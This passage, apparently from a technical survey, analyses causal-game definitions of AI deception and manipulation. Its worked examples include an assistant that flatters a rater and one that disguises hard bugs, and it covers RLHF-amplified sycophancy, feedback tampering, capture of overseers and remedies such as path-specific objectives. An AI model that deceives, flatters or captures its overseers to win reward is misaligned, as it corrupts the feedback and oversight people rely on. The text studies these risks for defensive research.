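The previous section described two humans in the shutdown game, one who understands the equilibrium and one who takes the AI's help as proof of alignment. Acceptance doesn't distinguish between them. Both leave the AI running and would shut it down if they observed that it was unaligned, so both count as believing that it is aligned. If the target in the war game understands the equilibrium, it is in the first human's position, because it knows that one defender in ten is weak. It has taken a reasonable risk, but under the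 definition it has a false belief whenever the risk turns out badly. Mahon's survey distinguishes not knowing the capital of Estonia, which is ignorance, from thinking that it is Riga, which is error.

Belief in the ordinary sense also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains that philosophers often measure it on a scale from 0 to 1 by the bets a person would accept. Acceptance is all or nothing, and the probability at which it switches depends on the stakes. In the war game, the target holds back as long as it thinks the signaller is more likely to be strong than weak. By the behavioural test, it therefore believes that the signaller is strong whether it gives this a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Now suppose that attacking a weak signaller is worth 10 to the target instead of 1. Against a signaller that always defends, attacking is worth 1 on average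 and holding back is worth 0.9, so the target attacks. By the same test, it now believes that the signaller is weak, although it gives this a probability of only 0.1. Similarly, a cautious overseer who rejects any program with a 5% chance of serious harm would count as believing that each rejected program is harmful.

The dependence on stakes is sometimes reasonable. The same encyclopedia entry discusses a lottery ticket holder who is 99.99% sure of losing but who, many people feel, does not quite believe it. Defining belief as acceptance gives the same result, because the holder keeps a ticket that someone who knew it would lose would throw away. But a threshold is a crude way to measure deception. Suppose an overseer needs 50% confidence to approve something. An assistant that misleads the overseer into being 51% confident instead of 49% may count as a deceiver because it changes the decision.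 One that uses false claims to raise the overseer's confidence from 60% to 95% does not count, because the overseer would have approved anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

Under this definition, a target also cannot believe a proposition that makes no difference to its choices. Suppose an assistant lies about how it found a solution, and the overseer would approve the solution whatever its origin. The overseer doesn't respond to the proposition and so doesn't believe it, even if they would sincerely repeat it to a colleague. Acceptance is defended on the grounds that a signaller interested only in the target's behaviour has no use for beliefs that don't affect it. This is true in a game with one decision, but an overseer who remembers the lie may act on it months later when deciding how much to trust the assistant. The definition will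 classify this as deception only if the model includes that later decision.

The signaller's side has a similar gap. An agent that always acts the same way counts as believing nothing. Suppose an assistant reports every program as working, and on one occasion a faulty test misleads it as well. Because its report never varies, the assistant doesn't count as believing what it said. Compared with silence, it intends the approval, so it has deceived the overseer even though the test gave it every reason to think the program worked. It hasn't deceived the overseer if the comparison is with the honest policy, since an honest assistant would have made the same report. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, sets a higher standard, requiring a deceptive agent to privately maintain an accurate representation of the truth while it misleads. The three conditions, like Carson's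 definition, require only that the signaller lacks the false belief, so an agent that never finds out the truth can still qualify. The AI that withholds the unread intelligence report in the previous section's example qualifies when the human holds back and the report predicts an attack.

The definition also leaves out failed attempts. "Deceive" is a success verb, as Mahon points out in his survey, so a signaller whose target sees through the signal has not deceived. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) provide a way to describe such attempts in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (multi-agent influence diagrams, from which causal games developed). Their models drop the assumption of a common prior and give each agent its own beliefs about the game, with probabilities where it is unsure, and about what the other agents believe.

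In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and wants the human to deploy it. It believes that the human wants to deploy only a weak system and will judge its capabilities only from its own report, so it always reports low capabilities. But the human can see the capabilities directly and is testing for honesty, and refuses to deploy the system whenever it lies. The human has no false belief, so the AI deceives no one in the real game, although a highly capable AI meets all three conditions in the game it believes it is playing. An overseer would want to know about an AI like this, but an audit that looked only for successful deception in the real game would pass it. Models of this kind could also supply the graded beliefs needed for a continuous measure of deception, though Foxabbott and colleagues do not define such a measure.

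### Should deception require intention?

Cohen reports that the vast majority of thinkers regard intention as necessary for deception. The dictionary definition, causing someone to believe what is false, does not require it, and some philosophers accept that people can deceive unintentionally. Philosophers who require intention, such as Carson, use "mislead" for the wider category that includes unintentional cases. So far this is mostly a dispute about words, because both sides distinguish intentional from unintentional cases.

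A more substantial objection is that animals and plants deceive, though most of them cannot form intentions. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that human behavior is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead.

The function of a behaviour is, roughly, whatever it did in the past that explains why it persists. A predatory firefly that imitates another species' mating flash catches males because the flash misleads them, and this is why the behaviour survived. As *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* points out, someone misled by behaviour whose function is to mislead has not been misled by accident, even if nobody intended it. This answers the main argument for requiring intention, that only intention separates deception from error. The noisy submarine message and the mistaken call still fall outside the definition, because misleading people is not why honest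 reports or umpires' calls persist.

Hardman (2023), in *Unintentional deception still deceives*, makes a similar argument about doctors and patients. A critic had called Hardman's earlier definition of deception implausible because it left out intention. Hardman agrees that the definition was too broad but denies that adding intention is the right way to narrow it.

Shkolnikov defends requiring belief and intention with the example of a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces both a trade and a cover-up. Under a definition based only on outcomes, this would count as deceit, although nothing in the machine selects the cover-up for its effect on anyone. The example counts against such definitions but not against the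 functional view, since the coins have no history of being kept because they mislead.

Smith and colleagues single out strategic deception for a practical reason, which is that a system that deceives strategically might work against attempts to measure it. Developers can measure a tendency to flatter users from a system's behaviour, and train it away, without settling whether the system means to deceive. *AI Deception*, the survey that defines deception by its effects, also treats intention-based analysis as essential where a system has explicitly adversarial goals or its reasoning traces suggest strategic manipulation. This justifies a separate category for intentional deception, but not ignoring other forms of deception.

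Intention in the causal sense is close to function, because it concerns what a policy achieves and not any conscious plan. The two can give different answers when circumstances change after training. Suppose developers train the coding assistant with hurried overseers, so that training reinforces disguising hard bugs, and then stop rewarding approval. The assistant keeps disguising the bugs, and hurried overseers keep approving them. On the functional view, this is still deception, since the disguises persist because they misled people. On the causal view, the answer depends on what the utility variable contains. If it contains the reward developers now give, approval adds nothing to the assistant's utility, and the assistant intends nothing by the disguise. If training has left the assistant pursuing approval for its own sake, approval belongs in its utility and the intention remains.

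## What counts as manipulating the person who supplies the reward?

Manipulation is broader than deception, because an agent can manipulate someone who believes nothing false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might instead charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk, none of which requires a lie. Someone can also manipulate with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The recommender from an earlier section gets its user to watch by showing addictive content, without misinforming anyone.

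An AI system could use any of these methods to change an overseer's feedback. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They do not settle on a definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

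### A rater who enjoys compliments

An invented case shows how the accounts differ. An assistant answers questions, and a rater approves or rejects each answer. Whatever the assistant does, 70% of its answers are good and 30% are weak. The rater can tell them apart, and her instructions are to approve only the good ones. The assistant can add a compliment to its answer. A compliment has a 40% chance of putting the rater in a generous mood, and she then approves even an answer she knows is weak. She knows that the assistant compliments her to win approval.

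The diagram is

D → M → H → U, with Q → H

where D is the choice to compliment or not, M is the rater's mood, Q is the quality of the answer, H is the rating and U is the assistant's reward.

| Setting | Probability | Reward for a plain answer | Reward with a compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak answer, compliment would work | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak answer, compliment would not work | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
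| Expected reward | | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Under the previous section's definition, the assistant deceives no one. The rater has seen that the weak answer is weak, so she does not believe that it is good, even though she approves it.

### Incentives and intent

A causal diagram can express the first axis, incentives. Carroll and colleagues measure these by the instrumental control incentive, which requires a causal path from the assistant's action to its reward, here through the rater's mood. If her mood responded as though the assistant had paid no compliment, the expected reward would fall from 0.82 to 0.70, so the assistant has an incentive to influence it.

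An incentive to manipulate does not by itself make a system manipulative, because training may never lead the system to act on it. A system can also manipulate without that incentive. A language model might flatter people because it learned from text in which people flatter one another, and a diagram of its reward would not show this. Carroll and colleagues add that if a system does not distinguish a person's mood, beliefs and preferences the way people do, its planning may not look like planning to influence a mind.

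Evidence suggests that real training creates incentives of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied assistants that please users by agreeing with their mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the assistant to score well on it. The researchers used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

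Optimisation then enlarges the difference. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, the trained model gives a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose that half of the original model's replies agree with the mistake, and that agreeing always scores one point more. The share of agreeing replies then rises to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 2$. In a test of the prediction, Shapira and colleagues sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward favoured agreement, sampling more replies led to more agreement. On the other questions it led to less.

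The second axis, intent, separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a single flattering reply that a system produces while exploring at random. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They report no consensus on how to measure intent.

The causal definition of intention can be applied without evidence of planning. The reference policy here is to give plain answers, which would also earn 0.82 if the rater were certain to approve the weak answers in the table's second row. The assistant therefore intends her to approve them, and by the same calculation it intends her generous mood as a means. A looser standard, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Marcia Baron, requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. That standard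 would fit an assistant that pursues approval by whatever method works.

### Covertness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and they consider it a likely requirement for manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. On this view, the assistant does not manipulate the rater, because she knows what the compliments are for.

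This requirement is a problem because people are well aware of many tactics that they call manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. One response is that the influence can be obvious as long as the intention behind it is hidden. The verdict on this assistant would stay the same, because its intention isn't hidden either.

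A causal game has no built-in measure of awareness, but it can express one version of covertness. The encyclopedia quotes Alan Strudler's suggestion that manipulation works through a chain of events that has its effect only because the person is unaware of it. To test for this, a modeller could add an information link that shows the rater why the assistant compliments her, and see whether her rating changes. In this case it would not, because she already knows. The influence would be covert if the rater took the compliments as sincere and would ignore them if she knew the reason for them.

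It is also deceptive if belief means acceptance, because she then falsely believes that the compliments are sincere. If manipulation must be covert in Strudler's sense, a causal definition of it will cover little beyond deception and will leave out most of Irving's tactics.

The test is difficult to apply to real people. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. The system's designers may not know either, if they do not understand how it works.

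### Harm and the missing baseline

To define harm, a causal game needs a measure of what is good for the person and a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

Suppose the rater gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With plain answers, she averages 1. When the assistant adds compliments, she wrongly approves 12% of all answers and averages 0.88, but she also enjoys the compliments. If a compliment is worth 0.05 to her, her total is 0.93 and the assistant has harmed her. If it is worth 0.2, her total is 1.08 and she is better off, even though she makes just as many errors. We cannot tell from the causal diagram whether her enjoyment should count.

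The simplest baseline is the person's state before the interaction. Carroll and colleagues reject this baseline because people change without any manipulation, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its users informed. Other researchers try to estimate "natural shifts", meaning how the person would have changed without the system. They must decide what would replace the system. A recommender's users might otherwise see posts in random order, use a competitor's service or not go online at all.

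Finding a baseline for a rater is even harder, because without the system she would have nothing to rate. Plain answers are an obvious choice, but they may also bias her. Suppose she dislikes curtness so much that she rejects one in five good answers that come without a compliment. She would then reach the correct verdict on 86% of plain answers and 88% of answers with compliments, so flattery would make her ratings slightly more accurate.

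Some researchers avoid these problems by treating all intentional influence on people as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, because it is meant to change students' beliefs. They suggest asking people what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This is fairly practical for raters, because a developer can ask them in advance whether charm should affect their ratings.

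*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason, which places the harm in the process instead of the result. The compliments arguably qualify however much the rater enjoys them, because her mood overrides a judgement she has already made. In a causal diagram, this would appear as a path from the compliments to her rating that bypasses her assessment of the answer. The modeller would still have to decide which influences count as reasons.

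### Manipulating someone else's human

Game-theoretic definitions of manipulation include harm. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) starts with a purely graphical definition. An agent has a manipulation incentive over a target if one path runs from the agent's decision through the target's decision to the agent's reward, and another runs from the agent's decision to the target's reward. The flattering assistant meets both conditions, but so would an assistant that won approval by improving its answers, because the second path shows only that the target's reward can change, not whether it rises or falls.

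In an informal summary of the research below, Ward (2022) describes in words a later version of the definition, which also considers whether the influence lowers or raises the target's utility. An incentive to influence the target's action is a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers that utility and a cooperation incentive if it raises it. The flattering assistant has a manipulation incentive if a compliment is worth less than 0.12 to the rater, and a cooperation incentive if it is worth more.

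In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) study agents that have to infer their reward function from what a human says or does. They point out that when several people each have such an agent, one agent may gain by manipulating another agent's human, because this changes the reward function the other agent infers and therefore what it does.

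In their example, teams M and T each consist of a human and an agent with a shared reward. The agents make two types of vaccine. Team $j$'s reward is

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1 - \theta_j) N_2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of each type made, and $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the team's human prefers type one. Only the humans know their own preferences. They each say which type they prefer, and each agent then makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each. Team M's agent can also commit itself to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

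Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\theta_M$ is 0.8 and $\theta_T$ is 0.3. The agents initially treat every value of each preference as equally likely and the two preferences as unrelated. If the threat makes human T keep quiet, team T's agent doesn't know which type to make. Making 90 of one type would be worth 45 on average, so it makes 50 of each.

| | Human T answers | Human T keeps quiet |
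|---|---|---|
| Team T's agent makes | 90 of type two | 50 of each |
| Value of these vaccines to team M | 18 | 50 |
| Value of these vaccines to team T | 63 | 50 |

Team M gains 32 from the threat, and team T loses 13. Human T gives in because refusing would leave no vaccines. The threat is worthwhile on average even if team M's agent has not yet heard from its own human. The agent values vaccines made to human T's taste at 45 on average, and an even split at 50.

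This is a clear case of changing human feedback without causing a false belief. It is also not covert, because Human T understands the threat and responds rationally, so Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion.

The proposed remedy is to give the agents a Shared Value Prior, the assumption that all the humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, the agents assume that $\theta_M$ and $\theta_T$ differ by less than 1/18, so what human T says is evidence about what human M wants. If the humans name different types, their preferences must lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so each human's weight on their favoured type must be less than 5/9. At 5/9, making 90 of the favoured type is worth 50, the same as an even split. Below that, the even split is better for both teams.

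Suppose the preferences are 0.52 and 0.48, and both agents assume this. If both humans speak, each agent splits its production evenly, and team M's total reward is 100. If human T keeps quiet, both agents know only that human M prefers type one, so each makes 90 of it, and team M's reward is 93.6. When the humans would have named the same type, keeping human T quiet changes nothing. The threat therefore never helps team M and sometimes hurts it. Ward and colleagues explain that, in general, an agent will manipulate another's action only if influencing it is worth more than observing it, and that the remedy makes observing it more valuable.

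They list several drawbacks. Influence may still be worth more than information. Manipulation can itself be informative, since whether someone gives in to a threat reveals something about their preferences. The agent might also interrogate the human to extract as much information as possible. Finally, the assumption may be false.

In a comment on the informal summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the remedy is temporary at best, because the agent starts to manipulate the human once it has learned all it can about its reward by observing them. Shah was already wary of building in an assumption that might be false, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a temporary benefit. Ward agreed and was not sure he endorsed the remedy himself, but he thought it was the right type of solution because it changes the training environment to encourage cooperation. He suggested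 keeping the agent uncertain for longer, for example by modelling the human as uncertain too, or by modelling preferences as changing over time.

How much Shah's objection matters in the vaccine game depends on whether the preferences are within 1/18 of each other, as assumed. If they are, an agent that knows its own reward exactly can gain at most 5 by manipulating human T, because team T's agent already makes nearly what team M wants. If the preferences are actually 0.8 and 0.3, team T's agent, relying on the assumption, makes an even split when the humans disagree. Team M's agent could then gain 22 by keeping human T quiet, because team T's agent would follow human M's preference and make 90 of type one.

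Ward's summary also includes a theorem about feedback. If a manipulator can make a target behave in any way, and chooses that behaviour independently of what the target wants, an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from the target's behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer cannot tell whether it has. With the flattering assistant, about 15% of the approved answers are weak. If compliments always worked, the rater would approve everything, and a developer could not use her ratings to tell good answers from weak ones.

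### Trust or capture

Overseers may also become more lenient because an agent has earned their trust. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to separate this from manipulation. It considers why human overseers might make less use of their veto, the power to stop or change an AI system. They may have an accurate view of the agent and be satisfied with it, which is trust. Or the agent may have degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate, which Clark calls capture. Since the veto goes unused either way, the difference has to lie in the causal route to that outcome.

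Clark's diagram has five variables: the agent's policy (Π), its conduct (C), what the overseers observe (O), their decision whether to veto (V) and the outcome for the agent (U).

Π → C → O → V → U, with Π → U and possibly Π → O

The path criterion for instrumental control incentives does not distinguish trust from capture, because good conduct also affects the outcome through the overseers' observation. Clark therefore looks at the direct arrow from Π to O, which represents influence on what the overseers see that does not depend on what the agent does. If the agent's best policy would still benefit from controlling the observation after the path through conduct was removed, the agent has an incentive for capture. If keeping the observation truthful would not make its best policy do any worse, the agent influences the overseers only through its actual conduct, and their leniency is trust.

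The coding assistant that disguises hard bugs has an incentive for capture, because it would get less reward if its overseer always saw whether the program worked.

The flattering assistant is harder to classify. The rater already sees every answer accurately, so keeping her observation truthful would leave the assistant's reward at 0.82, and the test finds no capture. But her leniency is not trust in the ordinary sense, because she is no more confident in the answers than before. The compliments affect her decision through her mood, and Clark's diagram has no arrow for this. If the modeller adds and then blocks an arrow from Π to V, the reward falls to 0.70. Clark's verbal account would include this route, because it also counts control over the overseers' decision as capture. A modeller could instead treat the compliments as part of the assistant's conduct. Her leniency would then count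 as trust, because she observes the compliments accurately. The test therefore needs a rule about which conduct the overseer is meant to judge.

Clark acknowledges that the diagram, like the path criterion, does not show whether manipulation would benefit the agent. When overseers can no longer evaluate the agent's conduct, they cannot have informed trust in it, so Clark's test classifies all their leniency as capture, even if the agent is honest. The test is therefore least useful for the most capable systems.

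### Reliance that grows over time

Flattery can also affect how much a person relies on an assistant later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice, which the person is free to ignore. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. It changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

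where $\eta(m_t)$ is how much the message $m_t$ builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering messages have a high $\eta$.

The system's reward in each round is the person's approval, $q(m_t) + \alpha\varepsilon_t$. The first term depends on the message, and the second reflects that people who already rely on the system question its answers less and rate them higher. In each round, the system either gives the most helpful answer or "cultivates" reliance with a less useful message. Cultivating reliance lowers its immediate approval by $c$.

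In Oberman's worked example, $\alpha$ is 1, $c$ is 0.1, a cultivating message has an $\eta$ of 0.01, and reliance does not fade. The system values each round at 95% of the one before. If the person starts with no reliance, a cultivating message lowers the reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gain is 0.097, so the system should answer instead. With 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102, and cultivating becomes worthwhile. If the relationship has no end, the best policy is to send 64 cultivating messages and then give helpful answers forever. After those 64 messages, the person follows the advice about 47% of the time.

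In this example the advice always favours an easy task over a harder one that the person values and would otherwise do. The person's goals have not changed, but the person can now guarantee only 53% of the value they could have secured alone.

Oberman proves that a safety check at deployment cannot prevent a system from cultivating a person's reliance on it if the check only limits how far each message can move the person relative to their current reliance. Every message passes the check, but the messages still increase the person's reliance. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and frequent resets can remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed.

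In the rating case, a compliment increases immediate approval by 0.12 instead of reducing it. The assistant therefore has an incentive to flatter even in a single round, and shorter sessions would not remove it. Whether the rater loses any control in Oberman's sense depends on whether the compliments make her rely on the assistant. If every answer goes to a new rater, no reliance builds up, although 12% of the ratings are still wrong. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, and changes in what people want.

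### Two raters, different verdicts

A second rater responds to compliments differently. A compliment makes a weak answer look good to her four times in ten, and she does not notice the effect. The assistant's rewards are the same as before, but several of the verdicts change.

| Account | First rater, who is knowingly lenient | Second rater, who misjudges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deception with belief and intention | No | Yes |
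| Incentive to influence the rater | Yes | Yes |
| Intent, compared with plain answers | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness, as Carroll and colleagues define it | No | Yes |
| Harm to the rater, which Ward requires | If a compliment is worth less than 0.12 to her | If a compliment is worth less than 0.12 to her |
| Clark's test | Capture only if the diagram has a direct route to her decision | Capture |
| Oberman's loss of control | Only if her reliance grows | Only if her reliance grows |

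Telling the second rater which answers are weak would correct her ratings. The first rater already knows which are weak, so a developer would have to remove the compliments before she reads the answers, or stop rewarding the assistant for approval gained through compliments.

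## Which training methods remove the incentive, and at what cost?

A training method can remove an agent's incentive to influence its overseer by changing which effects of an action count towards the agent's reward. This usually means cutting a path from the decision to the utility in a causal diagram. Cutting the path has a drawback, because an agent learns what people want from their reactions and often has to affect people to be useful to them.

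### Learning a reward from feedback

Some agents learn what to aim for while they are already acting. The user gives feedback, a reward model turns it into a reward function, and the agent maximises that function. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace two routes from the agent's action to its reward:

A → S → R and A → S → D → R

Here A is the action, S is the resulting state of the world, D is the feedback and R is the reward. The agent can earn reward by changing the world (the shorter route) or by changing how the reward model scores the world (the longer route), which Everitt and Hutter call feedback tampering.

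In their worked example, an agent collects rocks or diamonds for a user who wants only one of the two. An expert has already told the agent, correctly, that the user wants diamonds. The agent can take two more actions. If it tries to collect a diamond, it succeeds one time in four, while it always succeeds in collecting a rock. It can also ask a fool, who says "rocks" whatever the user wants. The table shows the total reward the agent expects from two plans, depending on how it judges what it collects.

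| What the agent's reward depends on | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock |
|---|---|---|
| The latest feedback | 0.5 | 1 |
| The feedback it has now | 0.5 | 0 |
| The user's actual preference | 0.5 | 0 |
| The feedback a safe policy would have received | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that follows the latest feedback asks the fool, although the user gets nothing from the rock. More time makes this worse: with ten actions, the fool's plan would earn the agent 9, compared with 2.5 for honest work. The other three rows show designs that Everitt and Hutter propose to cut the path through D.

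In the simplest design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, as if later feedback would never change that function. This removes the incentive to ask the fool, but also the incentive to ask the expert. The agent learns only from feedback it happens to receive, and has no reason to preserve the user's ability to give any. Everitt and Hutter warn that it might remove that ability by accident, so the reward model must be accurate enough to reject any plan that would.

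This design gives the agent a reason to avoid feedback if the agent judges plans by its current reward function but also foresees that new feedback will change what it does later. For example, if the expert and the fool chase the agent to tell it their views, it runs away from both.

The second design bases the reward on what the user really wants, Θ, which the agent never observes directly:

Θ → R, Θ → D ⇢ A → S → R, with S → D

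Feedback is now only evidence about Θ. It can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent gains by making feedback more informative, not more favourable. Suppose the agent has ten actions, has received no feedback, and thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Collecting rocks throughout is worth 5 on average, while asking the expert first and then acting on the answer is worth 5.625. The agent therefore asks the expert, but not the fool, since asking the fool would waste an action.

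This works only if the agent has a correct model of how feedback arises, including what people say after being manipulated. The designer has to supply that model, because the agent cannot check it against a preference it never observes. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that trusts the fool as much as the expert. In the ten-action version, this agent would also value asking the fool at 5.625. If it asked the fool, it would then collect nine rocks, worth only 4.5 to the user on average, which is less than if it had never asked anyone.

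The third design rewards the agent according to the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a safe policy, such as one that never goes near the fool. The designer can train a reward model on this feedback without correcting it, but needs a policy known to be safe and a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened under it. For question-answering systems, Everitt and Hutter mention a more practical version that randomises whether the user reads the answer.

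### Learning that the agent can steer

A learning process can look neutral on average and still be open to manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child's reward is 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

A child might ask one parent which career to pursue. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. An AI system would have the same opportunity if it could choose between a strict overseer and a lenient one.

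They also define a weaker property. A process is "unriggable" if, whatever has happened so far, the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function that it can expect to end up with. Formally, the following sum must be the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

Here $h_m$ is the history so far, $h_n$ is a complete history, $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about its environment, and $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the average of the reward functions that the learning process might produce after $h_n$.

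This property does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if its side loses. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white victory or a black one, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by reversing the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

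Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

If the learning process is riggable, an agent may even take an action that lowers its reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose both parents would say "doctor", but the child can give up 0.5 reward to make the mother say "banker". This lowers the child's reward from 10 to 9.5 under the banker reward function, or from 1 to 0.5 under the doctor one. The child does it anyway, because it ends up with 9.5 instead of 1.

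### Path-specific objectives

Rewarding an agent for its effect on the world but not for its effect on feedback is one case of a more general method. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the method to "delicate state", which is any part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. A designer can train the agent as though its actions had no effect on those beliefs, without having to specify which beliefs it should encourage.

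The objective for a decision $A$ and a delicate variable $Z$ takes four steps to calculate:

1. Remove the arrows through which the decision affects $Z$, including indirect routes through other parts of the environment.
2. Choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and work out the value that $Z$ would have taken after it.
3. For each possible action $a$, calculate the utility with $Z$ kept at this value while everything else responds to $a$. Assume that the agent will choose its later actions by the policy $\pi$ that it now expects to follow.
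4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest result.

Apart from a constant that does not affect the choice, the objective is

$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar{a}},\, a}$$

The altered diagram has no path from the decision through $Z$ to the utility, so by the path criterion, an optimal agent for this objective has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

For the rater who enjoys compliments, the delicate variable is her mood and the default is a plain answer. The assistant then earns 0.70 with or without a compliment, because the calculation leaves out the generous mood a compliment puts her in.

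The designer has to choose the delicate variable carefully. In the coding case, it could be the overseer's false impression of the program or all of the overseer's feedback. The table shows the assistant's expected reward under each choice when the default action is to attempt a repair.

| Policy | Ordinary reward | False impression kept at default | All feedback kept at default |
|---|---|---|---|
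| Always repair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always disguise | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Repair easy bugs, disguise hard ones | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If training keeps only the false impression at its default, the assistant still has a reason to repair easy bugs but gains nothing by disguising hard ones. Keeping all the feedback at its default makes every policy equally good, so the assistant has no reason to work.

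Even with the better cut, the honest and selective policies score equally, as they did when the reward was based on independent tests, so the assistant might still disguise hard bugs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect. Their method therefore also requires the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays closed under random fumbling. They do not know how to prove that a real system is stable.

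A second difficulty is estimating the quantities the method requires. In the rater example, a developer can delete the compliments and see how the rater scores what is left. For effects that take more than one time step, Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments cannot identify them. Suppose a coding assistant works with an overseer for a month, and the overseer's trust changes which tasks it receives. No experiment could show how the month would have gone if the overseer's trust had developed as it would have under the default action while the work developed as it actually did. The developer has to rely on a causal model and its assumptions.

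### Shielding and a comparison in two games

Shielding does not change the diagram and checks each policy before the agent adopts it. Sahbane and colleagues compared it with a path-specific objective in two small games. In one, the war game, a weak signaller deceives its target by defending as a strong one would.

The path-specific algorithm removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision. It then fixes the target's behaviour so that it doesn't depend on the signal, and trains the signaller in this altered game. The signaller can now gain only by choosing the action that suits its type. An honest signaller gets this gain every time, while one that always defends gets it nine times in ten, so the signaller learns to be honest.

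In the second game, the signaller knows a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. It sends a report to the target, which then bets on the number. The signaller gains when the target bets correctly. But one time in ten, and the signaller knows when, it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2). A signaller that lies only on these occasions is still right 90% of the time, so the target does best to follow its reports.

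Sahbane and colleagues do not give the payoffs. Suppose the signaller earns 1 for a correct bet and, on the special occasions, 2 for a bet on the next number.

| Signaller | Signaller's average | Target's bets that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the true number | 1.0 | 100% |
| Reports the next number when that pays more | 1.1 | 90% |
| Trained with the arrow cut | 0.4 | 33% |

Cutting the arrow means the signaller's actions no longer affect its utility, so it learns nothing and the target can only guess. The method prevents deception here by preventing communication. Sahbane and colleagues point out that it would also stop an agent from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate with a person.

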